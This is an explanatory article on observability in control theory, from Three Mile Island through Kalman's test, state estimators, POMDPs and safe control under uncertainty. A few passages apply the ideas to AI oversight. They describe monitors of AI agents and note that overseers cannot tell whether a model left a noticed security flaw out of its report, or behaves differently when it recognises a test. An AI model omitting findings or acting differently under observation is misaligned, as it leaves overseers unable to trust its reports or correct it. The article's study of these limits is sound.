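# Observability and Safe Control: What a Controller Can Know of a System and Its World

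## Controllers, states and measurements

Observability is a concept from control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with steering systems and holding them steady. Broadly, it concerns how much an observer can work out about what is happening inside a system from its outputs. A controller here means whatever chooses a system's inputs to keep the system where it should be, such as a thermostat, a computer program, a pilot or a government agency. Observability matters for safety because a controller can respond only to what it measures, and it rarely measures everything relevant. This is also a problem for people who build and supervise artificial intelligence (AI), because they have partial evidence of what an AI system is doing and the system itself has partial evidence of the world it acts on.

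### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, trained operators lost control of the second nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, largely because they misjudged what was happening inside it. The reactor was running at 97 percent power when, shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. The steam generators remove heat from the water that cools the reactor, so that water grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut itself down. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open.

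A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. It showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

They also had no gauge to show whether water covered the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the reactor vessel didn't need one because it was always full in normal operation. The staff relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank with steam at the top that regulated the pressure. As long as that level was high enough, they assumed the core was under water.

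The operators soon made mistakes because of this assumption. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The level in the pressurizer kept rising, and about two and a half minutes later one of the operators, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because pressure is hard to control in a full system, and he later testified that the rising level made him think the pumps were adding too much water. About five and a half minutes into the accident, the water began to boil. Steam bubbles formed in the cooling system and pushed water out of the reactor vessel and up into the pressurizer, so the gauge reading rose further while the plant was losing water. The crew responded by draining off more water.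 When the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, the crew switched them off too.

By 6:48 a.m., as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been uncovered. Part of it melted. The NRC describes the accident as the most serious in American commercial nuclear power history, although the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

Ordinary speech tends to blur the state of a system, the measurements of it, and the controller's belief about it. At Three Mile Island, the state of the plant was an open valve and a falling water level. The measurements came from a light and a gauge. The crew believed that the valve was shut and the core was covered. A controller acts on its belief, so an error anywhere between the state and the belief can lead to a wrong action, and at Three Mile Island errors entered at several points.

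The light and the pressurizer gauge were poor evidence of what the crew needed to know. Elsewhere the evidence was good and did not reach anybody. Two valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed when they should have been open, and two lights on the panel correctly indicated as much. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, nobody knows why the crew missed the other, and eight minutes passed before an operator found the closed valves. (The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, though it added to the confusion.)

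The crew also had evidence of the leak but explained it away. Under a plant procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the relief valve indicated that the valve was open. Recorded readings reached 285°F. But the pipe usually ran hot because one valve or another leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, reasonably but wrongly attributed the high reading to heat left over from the valve's brief, proper opening. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, where leaking coolant collects. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and found the pressurizer level high and the pressure low, a combination he testified he had never seen. Together, these readings were probably enough to identify a leak, and a crew with better training might have found it with the same instruments.

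Afterwards the regulator sought to improve the instruments as well as the training. The NRC's *Task II.D*, part of its action plan after the accident, called for control rooms to show the position of relief and safety valves, and its *References and Guidance* lists a regulation on "direct indication" of that position. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, set out to evaluate one candidate, a sensor much like a microphone, fixed to the outside of the valve or to the pipe nearby. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests in which engineers fitted such sensors to six types of valve and found open valves 100 to 1,000 times louder than shut ones, depending on the type. Strictly speaking, this measurement is also indirect, since the operator must infer the position from the noise. But the noise comes from steam passing through the valve, so it depends on whether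 the valve is actually open and not on the command sent to it.

### States, inputs and outputs

Control theory gives these everyday notions an exact form. The *state* of a system consists of the variables which, together with future inputs and disturbances, fix how the system will behave. An *input* is something the controller sets. A *disturbance* is an influence that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or a failed pump. An *output*, or measurement, is what the controller receives back. If x stands for the state, u for the input, w for the disturbance and y for the output, two equations describe the system from one moment t to the next:

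x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = h(x(t), u(t))

The function f describes how the system changes, and h describes how its instruments respond. A fuller model adds an error term to the second equation, since no instrument is perfect. The panel light was flawed because its output depended on the command u but not on the part of x that recorded whether the valve was open, so watching the light could not reveal the valve's position.

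A cart on a spring is a simpler example. Let p be the cart's position, measured from the point where the spring is slack, and s its velocity. If the cart has mass m, the spring has stiffness k, the friction coefficient is b and the cart is pushed with force u, then p changes at the rate s, and s changes at the rate (u − b·s − k·p)/m. The state is the pair (p, s). Position alone is not enough, because two carts at the same position and under the same push will move differently if one is already moving left and the other right.

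If a cart's only instrument measures position, a single reading is consistent with the cart moving in either direction or standing still. Two readings a tenth of a second apart give a fair estimate of its velocity, even though no instrument measures velocity. The same idea underlies the strict definition of observability, which requires that outputs and known inputs over some period uniquely determine the state.

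The term "belief" can mislead when the controller is a machine. A simple thermostat has only its current reading, so calling that a belief is just shorthand. More elaborate controllers keep a running estimate of the state, or a set of probabilities over the states consistent with the evidence, and act on that.

### Fixed plans and feedback

A controller can follow a plan set in advance or adjust its actions to what it measures. Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback* distinguishes open-loop control, in which the controller does not use a measurement of the output it is trying to control, from closed-loop control, or feedback control, in which it does. A lawn sprinkler on a timer is open-loop, so it runs at six o'clock even if it is raining. A sprinkler controlled by a soil moisture sensor is closed-loop. It is also a regulator, which is a closed-loop system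 that holds an output steady against unknown disturbances. Teaching material from Caltech describes the feedback loop as a cycle of sensing, computation and actuation, where actuation is the step that changes something in the world.

Teaching material from HKUST, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses driving to show why a better plan cannot replace feedback. Nobody can drive by working out every turn of the wheel beforehand and then carrying out the list without observing where the car is. A slight error in the starting angle, or a slope in the road, carries the car further off line every second, and nothing in the list brings it back. In general, open-loop control can never stabilise an unstable system, one in which small deviations grow, but feedback can if it corrects them in the right direction.

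Feedback works only if the output varies with the state in the way that the controller assumes. At Three Mile Island, the crew had no feedback loop for the relief valve, because the indicator light showed only the command sent to it. They did have a loop for the cooling water, through the pressurizer level gauge, but it became misleading. In normal operation, a high level meant plenty of water. Once the system was boiling, the level could rise because water was leaving the reactor vessel, and each correction the crew made to lower the level took more cooling away from the core.

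If the operators had followed a fixed plan that morning, leaving the emergency pumps running and ignoring the gauge, the accident would have remained minor. This shows that a bad measurement can be worse than none, but not that open-loop control is safer in general.

### What is hidden, and from whom

Applying this vocabulary to AI requires a few more terms. A *language model* is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values (its *weights*), that developers train to predict what comes next in text. It writes one word or piece of a word at a time, basing each on all the text so far. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*, which differ with every input, while the weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. Many models write reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. An *agent* is a model that a surrounding program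 connects to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act, receive the result and choose its next action. A *monitor* is a person or program that examines a system's behaviour, reasoning text or activations for signs of trouble.

Suppose a company assigns an agent to look after one of its servers. The agent then takes part in three control problems, and something different is hidden in each.

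In self-regulation, the controller and the thing it controls belong to the same system. Examples include a reactor that shuts itself down, a person keeping their balance, and an agent checking its own work for mistakes. The regulating part cannot observe all of the system's state. A check the system runs on itself can also share the fault it is supposed to find. For example, if the same misunderstanding shaped both a piece of code and its test, the test will pass.

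In its dealings with the server, the agent is the controller and the outside world is the system. The agent sees only what its tools return. It might issue a command to stop a faulty process and get back a message confirming that the server accepted the request, while the process may still be running. The valve light posed the same problem, and the remedy is similar. The agent can ask for a list of running processes, a measurement that depends on the process and not only on the command.

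The company's engineers and the model's developer oversee the agent. Here people are the controller and the AI is the system, and their inputs include instructions, permissions, further training and the power to switch it off. A developer who runs the model on its own computers can record the weights, the activations and every word of text, which is far more data than the crew at Three Mile Island had on their reactor. These records determine what the model will write next, apart from the random draws usually used to choose words. But the developer does not know how to interpret the numbers, for example whether they show that the model has noticed a security flaw and left it out of its report. The company's engineers usually lack even the numbers if they reach the model over the internet. Unlike a valve, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

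An error in one of these problems can cause an error in another. If the agent treats the server's message as proof that the process has stopped, and says so in its summary, an engineer who reads the summary will come to share that mistaken belief, even though nobody intended to mislead anyone.

### Observability in software

Software engineers use "observability" in a related but different sense, usually to mean the records that a running program produces and how well those records let a team work out what went wrong. The three main kinds of record are logs, which are time-stamped notes of events; metrics, which are quantities followed over time, such as memory use or error rate; and traces, which follow a single request through all the programs that handle it. Companies now sell observability tools for AI agents too. A typical trace of an agent's run lists the model's input and output text,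 each use of a tool, and the time and cost of every step.

In software, observability is a matter of degree and good practice, and a team improves it by recording more data or more useful data. In control theory, observability is a mathematical property of a system together with its outputs, and the volume of data does not determine it. The cart on its spring is observable with a single instrument. A program that writes a million lines of log an hour is still not observable in this sense if two different internal states produce the same lines.

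More records can also make the operator's task harder. At Three Mile Island, about a hundred alarms went off within minutes of the first. Craig Faust, who was in the control room with Frederick, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it was giving him no useful information. Even a complete trace of an agent's run, with every message between the agent and the server, may not show whether the process stopped.

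## When measurements determine the state

For a large class of systems, an exact test developed by the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman shows whether the measurements determine the state. Claude Shannon's theory of information had established limits on communication that hold whatever the equipment. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Kalman sought similar limits for control, asking how much information, and of what kind, a controller needs for a given task.

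### Kalman's test

The test applies to linear systems, in which causes add up and scale. If you double the starting state and the inputs, the outputs double too. Two equations describe such a system:

x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

As before, x, u and y are the state, input and output. The state is now a list of n variables, and x′ is the rate at which they change. A, B and C are matrices, or tables of fixed numbers. A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the inputs affect it, and C which combinations of the state variables the instruments measure. The disturbance w from the general equations is omitted here but returns below.

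Such a system is observable if the outputs and known inputs determine its starting state, because the equations then give the state at every later moment.

A single output is rarely enough, because y usually contains fewer numbers than x. But the output also changes over time, and its rate of change carries more information:

y′ = CAx + CBu

y″ = CA²x + CABu + CBu′

The observer knows the inputs and can subtract every term that contains them. What remains is Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on, each of which is a known mixture of the unknown state variables. Stacking the matrices gives the observability matrix:

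O = [C; CA; CA²; … ; CAⁿ⁻¹]

The system is observable exactly when O has rank n, which means that n of its rows are independent, with none a combination of the others. This is the rule that n unknowns require n independent equations. Rows with powers of A above n − 1 would add nothing because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, those powers are combinations of the lower ones. The same matrix works for a system that moves in steps, with successive readings in place of successive derivatives.

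A cart coasts along a level track without friction. At each step its position p grows by its velocity s, which stays constant, so the rows of A are (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the instrument measures position, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, 1). These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart is observable. Readings of 3 and then 5 mean that p = 3 and p + s = 5, so the velocity is 2.

If a speedometer replaces the position sensor, C becomes (0, 1) and CA is also (0, 1), so the rank is 1. The speedometer reads 2 at every step whether the cart started at position 3 or position 300, so no number of readings can determine the starting position.

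The observer can still calculate the state when something pushes the system, as long as the push is known. Suppose a motor adds 1 to the velocity during the first step, so that the position readings are 3, 5 and 8. The observer can subtract the push's effect, 1, from the third reading to get 7, which is what the reading would have been without the push.

### What the outputs hide

The states that O maps to zero form the *unobservable subspace*. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, define an unobservable state as one that gives the same output as the zero state, whatever the input. For the cart with a speedometer, every state with zero velocity is unobservable. Any two states whose difference lies in this subspace are indistinguishable, because in a linear system the difference between their outputs for the same input depends only on the difference between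 the states. The speedometer can't distinguish (3, 2) from (300, 2), for example, because their difference, (297, 0), has zero velocity.

A system is *controllable* if, from any starting state, some input can bring it to rest at zero in a finite time. Kalman (1963) showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that every linear system divides into four parts, according to whether the inputs can affect each part and whether the outputs reveal it. Applying inputs to a system that starts at rest and recording its outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable.

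Kalman's example is a small electrical network with an inductor, which stores energy in a magnetic field, and a capacitor, which stores it as charge. If the components are suitably matched and the network starts from rest, the current it draws is always proportional to the applied voltage. An engineer testing it from outside would conclude that it was a plain resistor, even though the field and the charge inside were changing. Kalman complained that many errors in the literature came from treating a system and its input–output record as the same thing.

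Controllability and observability are also related by what Kalman called duality. Exchanging the roles of inputs and outputs and replacing A by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) turns an observable system into a controllable one, so any theorem about controllability yields a theorem about observability.

One such theorem, due to Kalman, identifies the sampling intervals that destroy controllability, and by duality the same intervals destroy observability. Without friction, for example, the cart on a spring from the previous section swings back and forth at a fixed rate. Half a cycle after any moment, it is the same distance from its rest position but on the opposite side, whatever its velocity was. If its position sensor takes a reading exactly every half cycle, the readings might run 3, −3, 3, −3, and its velocity cannot be determined from them. With almost any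 other interval, the cart would be observable.

### Why a hidden unstable mode defeats every controller

Whether a gap in the measurements matters for safety depends on what the hidden part of the system does when left alone. Peet's *Observability* writes the system in a form that separates the hidden variables from those that affect the output. The system is *detectable* if the hidden part is stable, so that any difference the outputs don't reveal dies away by itself. Lehigh University's *State Space Control* says the designer can often ignore such a hidden part. Ignoring it could still be unsafe, because a hidden temperature, for example, might do damage before it returns to normal.

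*Dynamic Systems 2014, Lecture 2* (Glad, 2014) gives two systems that differ by one minus sign. Both have the matrix A with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). LTH (2017), the engineering faculty at Lund University, uses the same matrix for an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright. In suitable units, and for small angles, the two state variables are the rod's lean and how fast the lean is changing.

Suppose the only instrument measures the lean plus its rate of change. The rank is 1, so the rod is unobservable. The hidden motion is a swing back from a lean at just the speed that brings the rod to rest upright. This motion fades, so the system is detectable. If the instrument measures the lean *minus* its rate of change, the rank is still 1, but the hidden motion is a fall. The reading stays at zero all the way down, whether the rod falls to the left or to the right.

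No controller can balance that rod using that instrument. The proof applies to any linear system with a growing hidden mode. A *mode* is a pattern of motion that keeps its shape while it grows or shrinks. Let v be a mode that grows at rate λ > 0, so Av = λv, and is hidden from the measurements, so Cv = 0.

Take two starting states, a and b, whose difference is v. Because v is unobservable, a and b give identical outputs for any given input. The controller chooses its inputs from the outputs, so it chooses identical inputs in the two cases. Now let d be the difference between the two states as they evolve. The inputs cancel:

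d′ = (Ax_b + Bu) − (Ax_a + Bu) = Ad

So d(t) = exp(λt)·v, which grows without limit. If both states stayed bounded, their difference would too, so at least one of them must grow without limit.

The argument places no restriction on the controller. It can have unlimited memory and computing power, and its rule can be as complicated as its designer likes. If it chooses at random, the argument applies to each possible run of random draws. (A mode that oscillates as it grows has a complex λ, and the proof needs only small changes.)

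The rod might start out leaning a hundredth of a degree to the left or to the right, falling at the matching speed in either case. After five units of time, the difference between the two cases has grown by a factor of about 148. Whatever the controller has done, the rod now leans by at least about 1.5 degrees in one of them, and after eight units by at least about 30. A push that reduces the lean in one case increases it in the other. Replacing the sensor with one that reports the lean alone gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which makes the rod observable.

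The cart with a speedometer is a borderline case. Two carts with the same velocity but different positions stay the same distance apart, so an error in the estimated position neither grows nor fades. Because the error doesn't fade, the cart isn't detectable. A controller can easily hold the cart's speed, but it can't stop the cart at a chosen point unless it knows where the cart started.

### Estimating the state

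Solving for the starting state once, from a handful of readings, is a fragile way to run a machine. Engineers usually prefer a state estimator, which control theory also calls an observer, that updates a running estimate as readings arrive. The standard design is named after David Luenberger, who developed it in the 1960s. It is a simulation of the system that receives the same inputs as the system itself, with a correction whenever the predicted output differs from the measured one. With x̂ for the estimate, the equation is:

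x̂′ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

The first two terms are the simulation. The bracket is the output error, and the matrix L, called the gain, sets how far the estimate moves in response. Without the correction, an error in the initial guess would evolve according to A, so it would grow for an unstable system. With the correction, the estimation error e = x − x̂ obeys e′ = (A − LC)e, as Chen shows in *Observers and Observer State FB*, and the designer can choose L to make the error shrink.

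For example, the coasting cart starts at position 3 with velocity 2, but the estimator starts from a guess of 0 for both. The correction gain adds twice the output error to the position estimate and the output error itself to the velocity estimate.

1. The sensor reads 3 and the estimator predicted 0, so the output error is 3. The next estimate is position 0 + 0 + 6 = 6 and velocity 0 + 3 = 3.
2. The cart is now at 5 and the estimator predicted 6, so the output error is −1. The next estimate is position 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 and velocity 3 − 1 = 2.
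3. The cart is at 7 with velocity 2, so the estimate is exact, and it stays exact.

Kalman proved that an observable system with n state variables always has an estimator of this kind, which finds the exact state after at most n readings. Luenberger (1971), in *An Introduction to Observers*, shows that in continuous time the designer can choose the gain to make the error evolve in any desired way, including decaying arbitrarily fast, if and only if the system is observable.

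In an unobservable system, an error in the unobservable subspace contributes nothing to y − Cx̂, so the correction doesn't affect it and it follows e′ = Ae whatever the gain. The estimate converges only if this error decays on its own, which is the definition of detectability. This explains why one rod in Glad's pair of systems has a converging estimator and the other doesn't.

An estimator that corrects itself quickly also reacts strongly to errors in the readings. With the gains of 2 and 1, a single position reading that is wrong by 1 throws the next position estimate off by 2 and the velocity estimate off by 1. Gains of 1 and 0.25 would reduce these errors to 1 and 0.25, but the initial position error of 3 would then fade gradually, to 2, then 1.25, then 0.75. Luenberger warned that a very fast estimator behaves like a differentiator and becomes highly sensitive to noise. LTH notes that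 a low gain, however, leaves the estimate exposed to disturbances and to mistakes in the model. According to IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, a common rule of thumb is to make the estimation error decay three to five times faster than the slowest motion of the controlled system.

A great practical advantage of the estimator is that engineers can design it separately from the controller. They first design a controller as if it could measure the whole state, then feed it the estimate. Luenberger showed that, for a linear system and a linear control rule, the combination has exactly the modes of the original design plus those of the estimator, so it is stable if both are. This guarantee covers only the long run, and the controller may still act on early estimates that are badly wrong.

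### Observability under noise

The rank test gives only a yes or no answer, and when measurements are noisy, a yes can be of very little use. If the speedometer on the earlier cart is slightly faulty and reads the velocity plus one thousandth of the position, then C is (0.001, 1) and CA is (0.001, 1.001). These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart becomes observable.

With perfect readings, the observer could recover the position. The calculation multiplies the tiny difference between two readings by 1,000 to get the velocity, and by 1,000 again to get the position. But if each reading has a typical error of 0.01, the typical error is about 14 in the velocity and about 14,000 in the position, so the position is still unknown for any practical purpose.

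The *observability Gramian* measures this. For a system that moves in steps, it is the matrix

M = CᵀC + (CA)ᵀ(CA) + (CA²)ᵀ(CA²) + …

with one term for each reading, where the raised T marks a transpose. Kalman gives the corresponding integral for continuous time. If two starting states differ by d, then dᵀMd is the total squared difference between their two records of readings. When this number is zero for some d other than zero, the two states are indistinguishable and the system fails the rank test. When it is positive but far smaller than the noise, the records differ on paper and no observer can reliably tell them apart.

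The largest and smallest eigenvalues of M are the squared differences for states one unit apart in the most and least visible directions. For two readings from the faulty speedometer, they are about 2 and about 5 × 10⁻¹³. The rank test doesn't distinguish between these values because both are nonzero.

More readings help, because each adds a term to M. After 1,000 readings with independent errors, the typical error in the starting position falls below 2 units. But this holds only if the cart coasts exactly as modeled. If it accelerates by one ten-thousandth of a unit per step, the estimated starting position will be wrong by more than 100 units. When observability is weak, the estimate depends heavily on the model, and the measurements are least able to correct it.

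### When the model is incomplete

Everything so far has required a correct model, known inputs and a linear system. Real controllers rarely have all three.

The rank test examines only the matrices in a model, so its result may not apply to the actual system if the model is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer gauge stopped indicating how much water was in the reactor once that water boiled, and no analysis of the gauge's behavior in normal operation would have revealed the change. A large, persistent output error is often the first sign of such a problem, although a wrong model can still predict the outputs correctly.

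Unknown inputs can delay the state estimate even when the model is right. Suppose someone gives the coasting cart an unexpected push after each position reading. Two readings still give its average velocity between them, but its velocity after the latest push remains unknown until the next reading, so the estimate is always one step behind.

An unknown influence is worse when it affects the readings in the same way as a state variable. Suppose the cart is on a belt that may itself be moving at a steady speed. Readings of 3 and 5 fit a cart rolling at 2 on a still belt, or one rolling at 1 on a belt moving at 1. If the belt's speed is added to the state as a constant third variable, the observability matrix has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). Its rank is 2, but determining the state requires a rank of 3. More position readings don't help, but a second sensor that measured how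 the wheels turn would. A constant, unknown error in the position sensor has a similar effect, because the readings then fit many combinations of position and error.

Adding unknown quantities to the state is a general technique. Course material from Linköping University uses it to estimate a model's unknown parameters, such as a friction coefficient, together with the state, but includes a warning that the method has many traps. One difficulty is that the friction coefficient multiplies velocity, so the enlarged system is no longer linear when both are unknown.

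In a nonlinear system, observability can depend on where the system is and on what the controller does. Suppose an instrument measures the square of the cart's position. Readings of 9 and 25 fit four starting states, because the position could be 3 or −3 and then 5 or −5. A third reading of 49 rules out two of them. The other two, position 3 with velocity 2 and position −3 with velocity −2, give the same readings as long as the cart coasts. An observer who already knows roughly where the cart is can still follow it, so engineers distinguish *local* observability, which separates a state from its near neighbours, from global observability. Tests for local observability replace the rows of the matrix O with successive derivatives of the output and check the rank around a given state. No single rank calculation determines whether nonlinear systems in general, including neural networks, are globally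 observable.

Pushing the cart can reveal which side it is on. In a linear system, a known input adds the same known amount to the output from every starting state, so it can't help distinguish them. It can help here because the sensor reads the square of the cart's position. If the motor adds 1 to the velocity during the first step, the cart that started at 3 goes to 5 and then 8, while its mirror image goes from −3 to −5 and then −6. The third reading is 64 for one and 36 for the other, so the observer can tell them apart.

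## Acting safely when several states fit the evidence

A controller often has to act before its measurements determine the state. The cart with the squared-position sensor, for instance, may be at 3 or at −3 when the controller chooses its first push. The controller can assign each possible state a probability and choose the action that does best on average. A stricter approach is to ignore the probabilities and choose an action that is safe in every state that fits the evidence.

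### Putting probabilities on states

The standard model for the first approach is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research to AI planning. It has six components:

- S, a finite set of states
- A, a finite set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
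- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, a finite set of observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′

The first four alone make a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the controller always knows the current state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The controller chooses actions by a rule called a *policy*, and the goal is to maximize the expected total reward. If the process has no fixed end, the model usually multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that the total stays finite.

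In a POMDP the controller keeps a *belief state* b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After the controller takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

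Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four squares, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. When the robot tries to move, it goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, but stays where it is if it would hit a wall. At first the robot is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east and does not see the goal.

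If the robot started in square 1, it has moved to square 2 with probability 0.9 or stayed put with probability 0.1. If it started in square 2, it must have slipped back to square 1, because a successful move would have reached the goal. That slip had a probability of 0.1. If it started in square 4, the wall kept it there with probability 0.9. The weights are therefore 0.2/3 for square 1 and 0.9/3 each for squares 2 and 4. Dividing by their sum gives 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, the probabilities are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is probably against the east wall, although every square it has seen looked the same.

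The belief state contains all the information from the past that bears on the present state, so a controller that computes it correctly can discard its record of actions and observations without losing any expected reward. The most probable state alone is not enough. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Its average position would be between floors, and the likelier floor alone would leave out the uncertainty that gives the robot a good reason to read the signs on the wall.

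### The tiger problem

Their best-known example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The controller earns 10 points for opening the reward's door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses 1 point. When it listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and behind the wrong door otherwise. After the controller opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the game continues.

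Before the controller listens, the tiger is behind either door with probability 0.5, and opening a door has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. After one report that the tiger is on the left, the right-hand door is safe with probability 0.85. Opening it has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the controller would still lose on average by acting on the more likely state.

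A second report on the same side changes the sign. Two correct reports have probability 0.85² = 0.7225 and two wrong ones 0.15² = 0.0225, so the tiger is where the reports put it with probability 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97. Opening the other door is now worth about +6.7. Two reports that disagree cancel out and return the belief to 0.5, so only the lead of one side over the other matters:

| Lead in reports | Probability that the leading side has the tiger | Average value of opening the other door |
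|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Over many rounds, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two reports. This takes about 2.7 reports on average, and each round earns about 4 points after subtracting the points lost by listening. Waiting for a lead of three would earn more per round, about 5.2 points, so it is the better policy for someone who plays only once. Over many rounds it does worse because each round takes longer, and the average per step falls from about 1.1 points to 1.0.

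Listening never moves the tiger or opens a door, and its immediate reward is always negative, so it is useful only because it improves later decisions. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 85 to 65 percent, the best policy was to keep listening until one door had five more reports of the tiger than the other. With a lead of four, opening a door would have gained about 1.5 points on average, but listening again had a higher expected total reward.

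The model has no separate category for actions that gather information, since nearly every action both provides information and affects progress toward the goal. A robot that stops to ask for directions learns the route but arrives later, and one that drives into a wall is delayed but learns that the corridor is a dead end.

### Safety in every state that fits

Even the best policy in the tiger problem opens the wrong door about once in 33 times. A larger penalty would make the controller listen longer, but no number of reports would bring the risk to zero, because each has some chance of being wrong. Under a stricter standard, an action is safe only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations. Both positions of the tiger always fit, so a controller following this standard would listen forever. The standard is more useful where measurement errors are bounded, because measurements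 can then rule states out.

Requiring an action to be safe in every state that fits the evidence can leave a controller with no acceptable action. Suppose a drone must land within a minute on pad A or pad B. One of the pads is under water, and in the dark the camera cannot show which. Landing on the dry pad is safe, but either pad could be the flooded one, and hovering until the battery runs out is unsafe in both cases. So no single action is safe in both states, even though each state has a safe action.

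Choosing a pad at random does not help much. If the drone chooses pad A with probability p, it is lost with probability p when A is flooded and 1 − p when B is flooded, so the chance of loss in the worse case is at least one half. A person who rates an AI's work from a partial record is similarly restricted, because they must give the same rating to two pieces of work that leave the same record.

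The drone has to find out earlier whether pad A is flooded. If a low pass over the pad takes two minutes and shows this, a drone with three minutes of battery left can look first and then land safely. Its safety rule must therefore cover the pass as well as the landing, and require the drone to start the pass while it still has at least three minutes of battery.

This reasoning gives a general procedure for a system with finitely many states. The controller tracks the set of states that fit everything so far, without probabilities. To find the sets from which it can stay safe indefinitely:

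1. List every set of states that contains no unsafe state.
2. Cross out any set for which no single action works. An action works if every observation that could follow it leads to a set still on the list.
3. Repeat until a full pass crosses out nothing.

For each remaining set, the controller has an action that is safe in every state in the set and leads to another remaining set. The procedure always ends because the list starts out finite. It can be slow, however, because n states form 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets, which is 1,023 for ten states and about a million billion for fifty.

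### Supervisors that can block events

Wonham and other control theorists studied a similar problem in *discrete-event systems*, such as production lines and communication protocols, whose state changes only when an event occurs. A supervisor monitors the events and can block some of them, but it cannot block *uncontrollable* events, such as breakdowns, or detect *unobservable* ones. A specification lists the event sequences the designer wants to permit.

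In *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988), Lin and Wonham gave the condition under which a supervisor can enforce a specification exactly, permitting every sequence on the list and no other. The specification must be both controllable and observable. It is controllable if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. It is observable if any two permitted sequences that look the same to the supervisor call for compatible decisions about what may happen next. (A fuller version adds a condition to ensure that the system can always finish its task.)

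A machine loads parts made of new or recycled metal and then presses them. Pressing recycled parts is dangerous, so the specification allows the machine to load either kind but press only new ones. The specification is controllable because the supervisor can block the press. It is not observable because no sensor shows which metal was loaded, so the supervisor cannot tell when pressing is allowed. A sensor that recognised the metal would make it observable. But if the press fired automatically once a part was in place, then even with that sensor the supervisor could not stop it from pressing a recycled part, and the specification would no longer be controllable.

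When a specification fails the test, a supervisor may still be able to enforce a narrower one. It could let the machine load both metals and never press or, if it can lock the bin of recycled parts, load only new metal and always press. Both rules are safe, but the supervisor cannot combine them, because permitting everything that either rule permits brings back the original problem. So there may be no single most permissive safe supervisor under partial observation, and the designer has to choose which actions to rule out.

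Lin and Wonham's observability requires less than the rank test, because the supervisor only has to distinguish situations that call for different decisions, not determine the state. Checking the condition also takes fairly little computation. In a lecture handout from Çankaya University, Schmidt gives a test whose running time is polynomial in the sizes of the system and specification models.

### Braking with imperfect instruments

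When errors are small and have known limits, a controller can often handle them by leaving a margin. Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, which gives 400/10 = 40 m. With exact knowledge, the car must start braking by the time the obstacle is 40 m away.

Now suppose the speedometer may be wrong by up to 1 m/s and the distance sensor by up to 3 m. With a reading of 20 m/s, the car may really be doing 21, and then it needs 441/10 = 44.1 m. The obstacle may also be 3 m closer than the reading. The car must therefore brake when the distance reading falls to 47.1 m:

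braking distance on the sensor = (measured speed + speed error)²/2a + distance error

Because of the uncertainty, the car must allow an extra 7.1 m for braking on every trip, even when the instruments are right. If the true speed is 19 m/s and the true distance is 50.1 m, the car stops 14 m short. At 40 m/s the same two errors add 11.1 m, because an error in speed changes the braking distance more at higher speeds.

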